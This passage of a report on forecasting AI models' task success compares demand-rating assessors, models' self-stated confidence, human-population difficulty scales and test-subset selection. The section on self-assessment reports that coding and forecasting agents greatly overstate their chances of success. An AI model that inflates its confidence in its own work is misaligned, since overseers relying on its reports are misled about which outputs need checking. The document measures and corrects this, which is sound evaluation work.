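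To turn the 18 ratings into one probability, the researchers trained an assessor, a separate program that predicts whether a model will succeed on a task. Their assessor also uses a score for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two assessors that work directly from the question's text: a fine-tuned Llama model and a simpler program that uses averaged word vectors. The data covered 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates.

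| Questions predicted | Demand ratings: AUC / calibration error (points) | Fine-tuned Llama | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 / 1.1 | 0.84 / 4.3 | 0.81 / 3.2 |
| New tasks | 0.81 / 2.2 | 0.79 / 7.5 | 0.74 / 4.7 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 / 3.7 | 0.69 / 12.1 | 0.48 / 11.4 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranks questions just as well as the demand ratings do, but it took 300 hours of processor time per model, compared with four seconds for the ratings. The ratings have an advantage on new benchmarks, where the word vectors do no better than chance. The ratings also lose accuracy there, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their data contained too few very hard questions to identify where strong models fail. The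 data also included few tasks that resemble an agent's work, so a company would have to test the method again on its own jobs.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a blog post about the research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. In the 2025 paper, the AUCs for these two models on familiar tasks were 0.88 and 0.87, so the 88% may be an AUC rather than the share of correct predictions. The difference matters because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time.

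### Asking the model

The easiest predictor to obtain is the model's own stated confidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected such estimates for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model reviewed each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave newer agents simulated financial data and asked how likely their forecasting models were to beat a simple average. That study's figures cover only cases where the agent concluded that its model would win.

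| Model | Work | Average stated chance (%) | Actual success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Programming | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 61 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Forecasting | 59 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Forecasting | 69 | 48 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Forecasting | 66 | 35 |

Smaller models can be more overconfident about their own performance. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before they started command-line tasks. All were overconfident, from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

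A company can correct the average forecast by fitting a logistic curve from stated confidence to observed success. In Kaddour and colleagues' data, this cut the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex from 42 points to 1. But the curve can't improve how well the forecasts rank tasks, and the AUC for that model's reviews was only 0.58. The corrected forecasts would be close to 35% for nearly every task, so they would give little help in deciding which patches to check.

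The wording of the question can matter. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs raised the AUC for Claude from 0.55 to 0.64, although with 100 tasks this could be chance. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that asking how much effort a task would take predicted failure best on tasks that required a lot of reasoning, while confidence worked better for looking up facts. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is more positive about confidence for ranking tasks, but also finds that it needs correction before being read as a probability.

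The best approach is to add stated confidence to the fitted curve as one more input and keep it only if it improves the Brier score on held-out jobs. In Liu's forecasting test, stated confidence improved the score by at most 0.005 once the agent's yes-or-no conclusion was known.

### Scales anchored to the world population

ADeLe's levels have a problem of their own, because level 4 in reasoning isn't necessarily as difficult as level 4 in knowledge. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to give them a common unit, the share of the world's population that would succeed. If p is that share, the level is

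L = −log_B(p)

so each further level divides the share of successful people by the base B. ADeLe's designers had assumed a base of 10 for every scale.

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. The researchers took results from school tests such as PISA and TIMSS, the reasoning test ICAR and other collections, described the people tested to a language model, and asked it to estimate the worldwide success rate. They could check the method only on a smaller scale, by having models use one subgroup's results, such as those of younger people, to estimate the full sample's. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for using the subgroup's rate unchanged. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the error was 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted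 subgroup rates, so the language models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse.

The resulting base is about 32 for the volume of material in a task, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, but close to 1 for comprehension, which means that higher comprehension levels were barely harder for people. Comparing a model's raw levels across scales is therefore misleading. The new values are also uncertain. On the social understanding scale, higher levels even came out easier than lower ones, probably because the scale had too few difficult questions.

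A better human scale would make ability profiles easier to interpret, but the company would still need its own data, because the scale estimates how many people could do a task, not how often a model will succeed at it. For a programming job, it is also more useful to compare the model with a programmer than with a randomly chosen person.

### Choosing a smaller test set

Running every job with every model is expensive. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, published in November, compared 14 ways of choosing a subset without first running the agent. They used existing results for 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks. With a fifth of the tasks, the typical errors in estimating an agent's full score included these:

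| Benchmark | Random choice (points) | Category partition (points) | Tasks rated hardest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 1.8 | 25.8 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 4.8 | 1.7 | 26.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 3.0 | 3.6 | 17.2 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 4.2 | 13.8 | 29.3 |

Category partition sorts tasks into groups by features such as project, type and length, then takes one from each group in turn. It had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks and beat random choice overall, but the USACO result shows it can be badly wrong. Random choice is safer for a company that hasn't checked category partition on its own work.

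Testing on the tasks that a language model rates hardest greatly underestimates the success rate, but it is the best way to find weaknesses. Among 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, this method typically exposed 53 failures, compared with 27 for random selection. A company that wants both an estimate and a list of weaknesses should keep two sets of tasks. The sampling error formulas don't apply to the hard set, since, as Milletarì and Kundu note, deliberately selected tasks may require a different sampling model.

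For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, category partition cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a score that differed from the full score by 0.8 points. But even the full score has a standard error of about two points.

### New models, new tools and unfamiliar work

A conversion that passes every test on old data can still fail on the next model. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) studied methods that predict a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a few questions, based on how other models answered all of them, in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. Their best method was more accurate than its rivals when it learned from 30 or 50 other models, but it performed poorly with very few. A company that has tested only five models has very few to learn from, and a newly released model may also be stronger than all five.

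Ge and colleagues' method has no ability value for a model or scaffold that was not in its data. It also assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, but they warn that this may stop being true as developers train models for particular scaffolds. If a new model and a new scaffold arrive together, the company's only option is to test the combination.

Models can perform differently on work that looks similar to the sample. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied greatly even between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, so good results on one were weak evidence about another. *Beyond the high score* (2025) points out that an assessor's fitted values would also change with a different mix of test tasks. If the longest job in the sample took eight hours, a forecast for a 40-hour job depends mostly on the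 shape of the curve.

Disagreement between methods is one sign that a forecast may be unreliable. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, uses disagreement between predictors to help estimate how reliable each prediction is. A company can likewise fit two or three reasonable curves and report the full range of their forecasts.

The company should report a range, not a single figure, and state the conditions under which it applies. In the earlier example, the forecast for an untested model was 70%, with typical errors of 10 points. The 95% range is then 49–87%, and the results from the 40 test jobs narrow it to 58–81%. Both ranges apply only if future work resembles the sample. Suppose a fifth of next year's jobs will be of a new type, on which the model might succeed anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. Giving that range a weight of one-fifth and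 the 58–81% range a weight of four-fifths produces an overall range of 50–81%.

A usable report might read: "With our current tools, we expect reviewers to accept between 50% and 81% of this model's fixes for bugs that take a programmer less than a day." The company should keep these forecasts and compare them with the actual results. In large follow-up samples, about 19 of 20 such ranges should contain the observed acceptance rate. If only 14 do, the ranges are too narrow.
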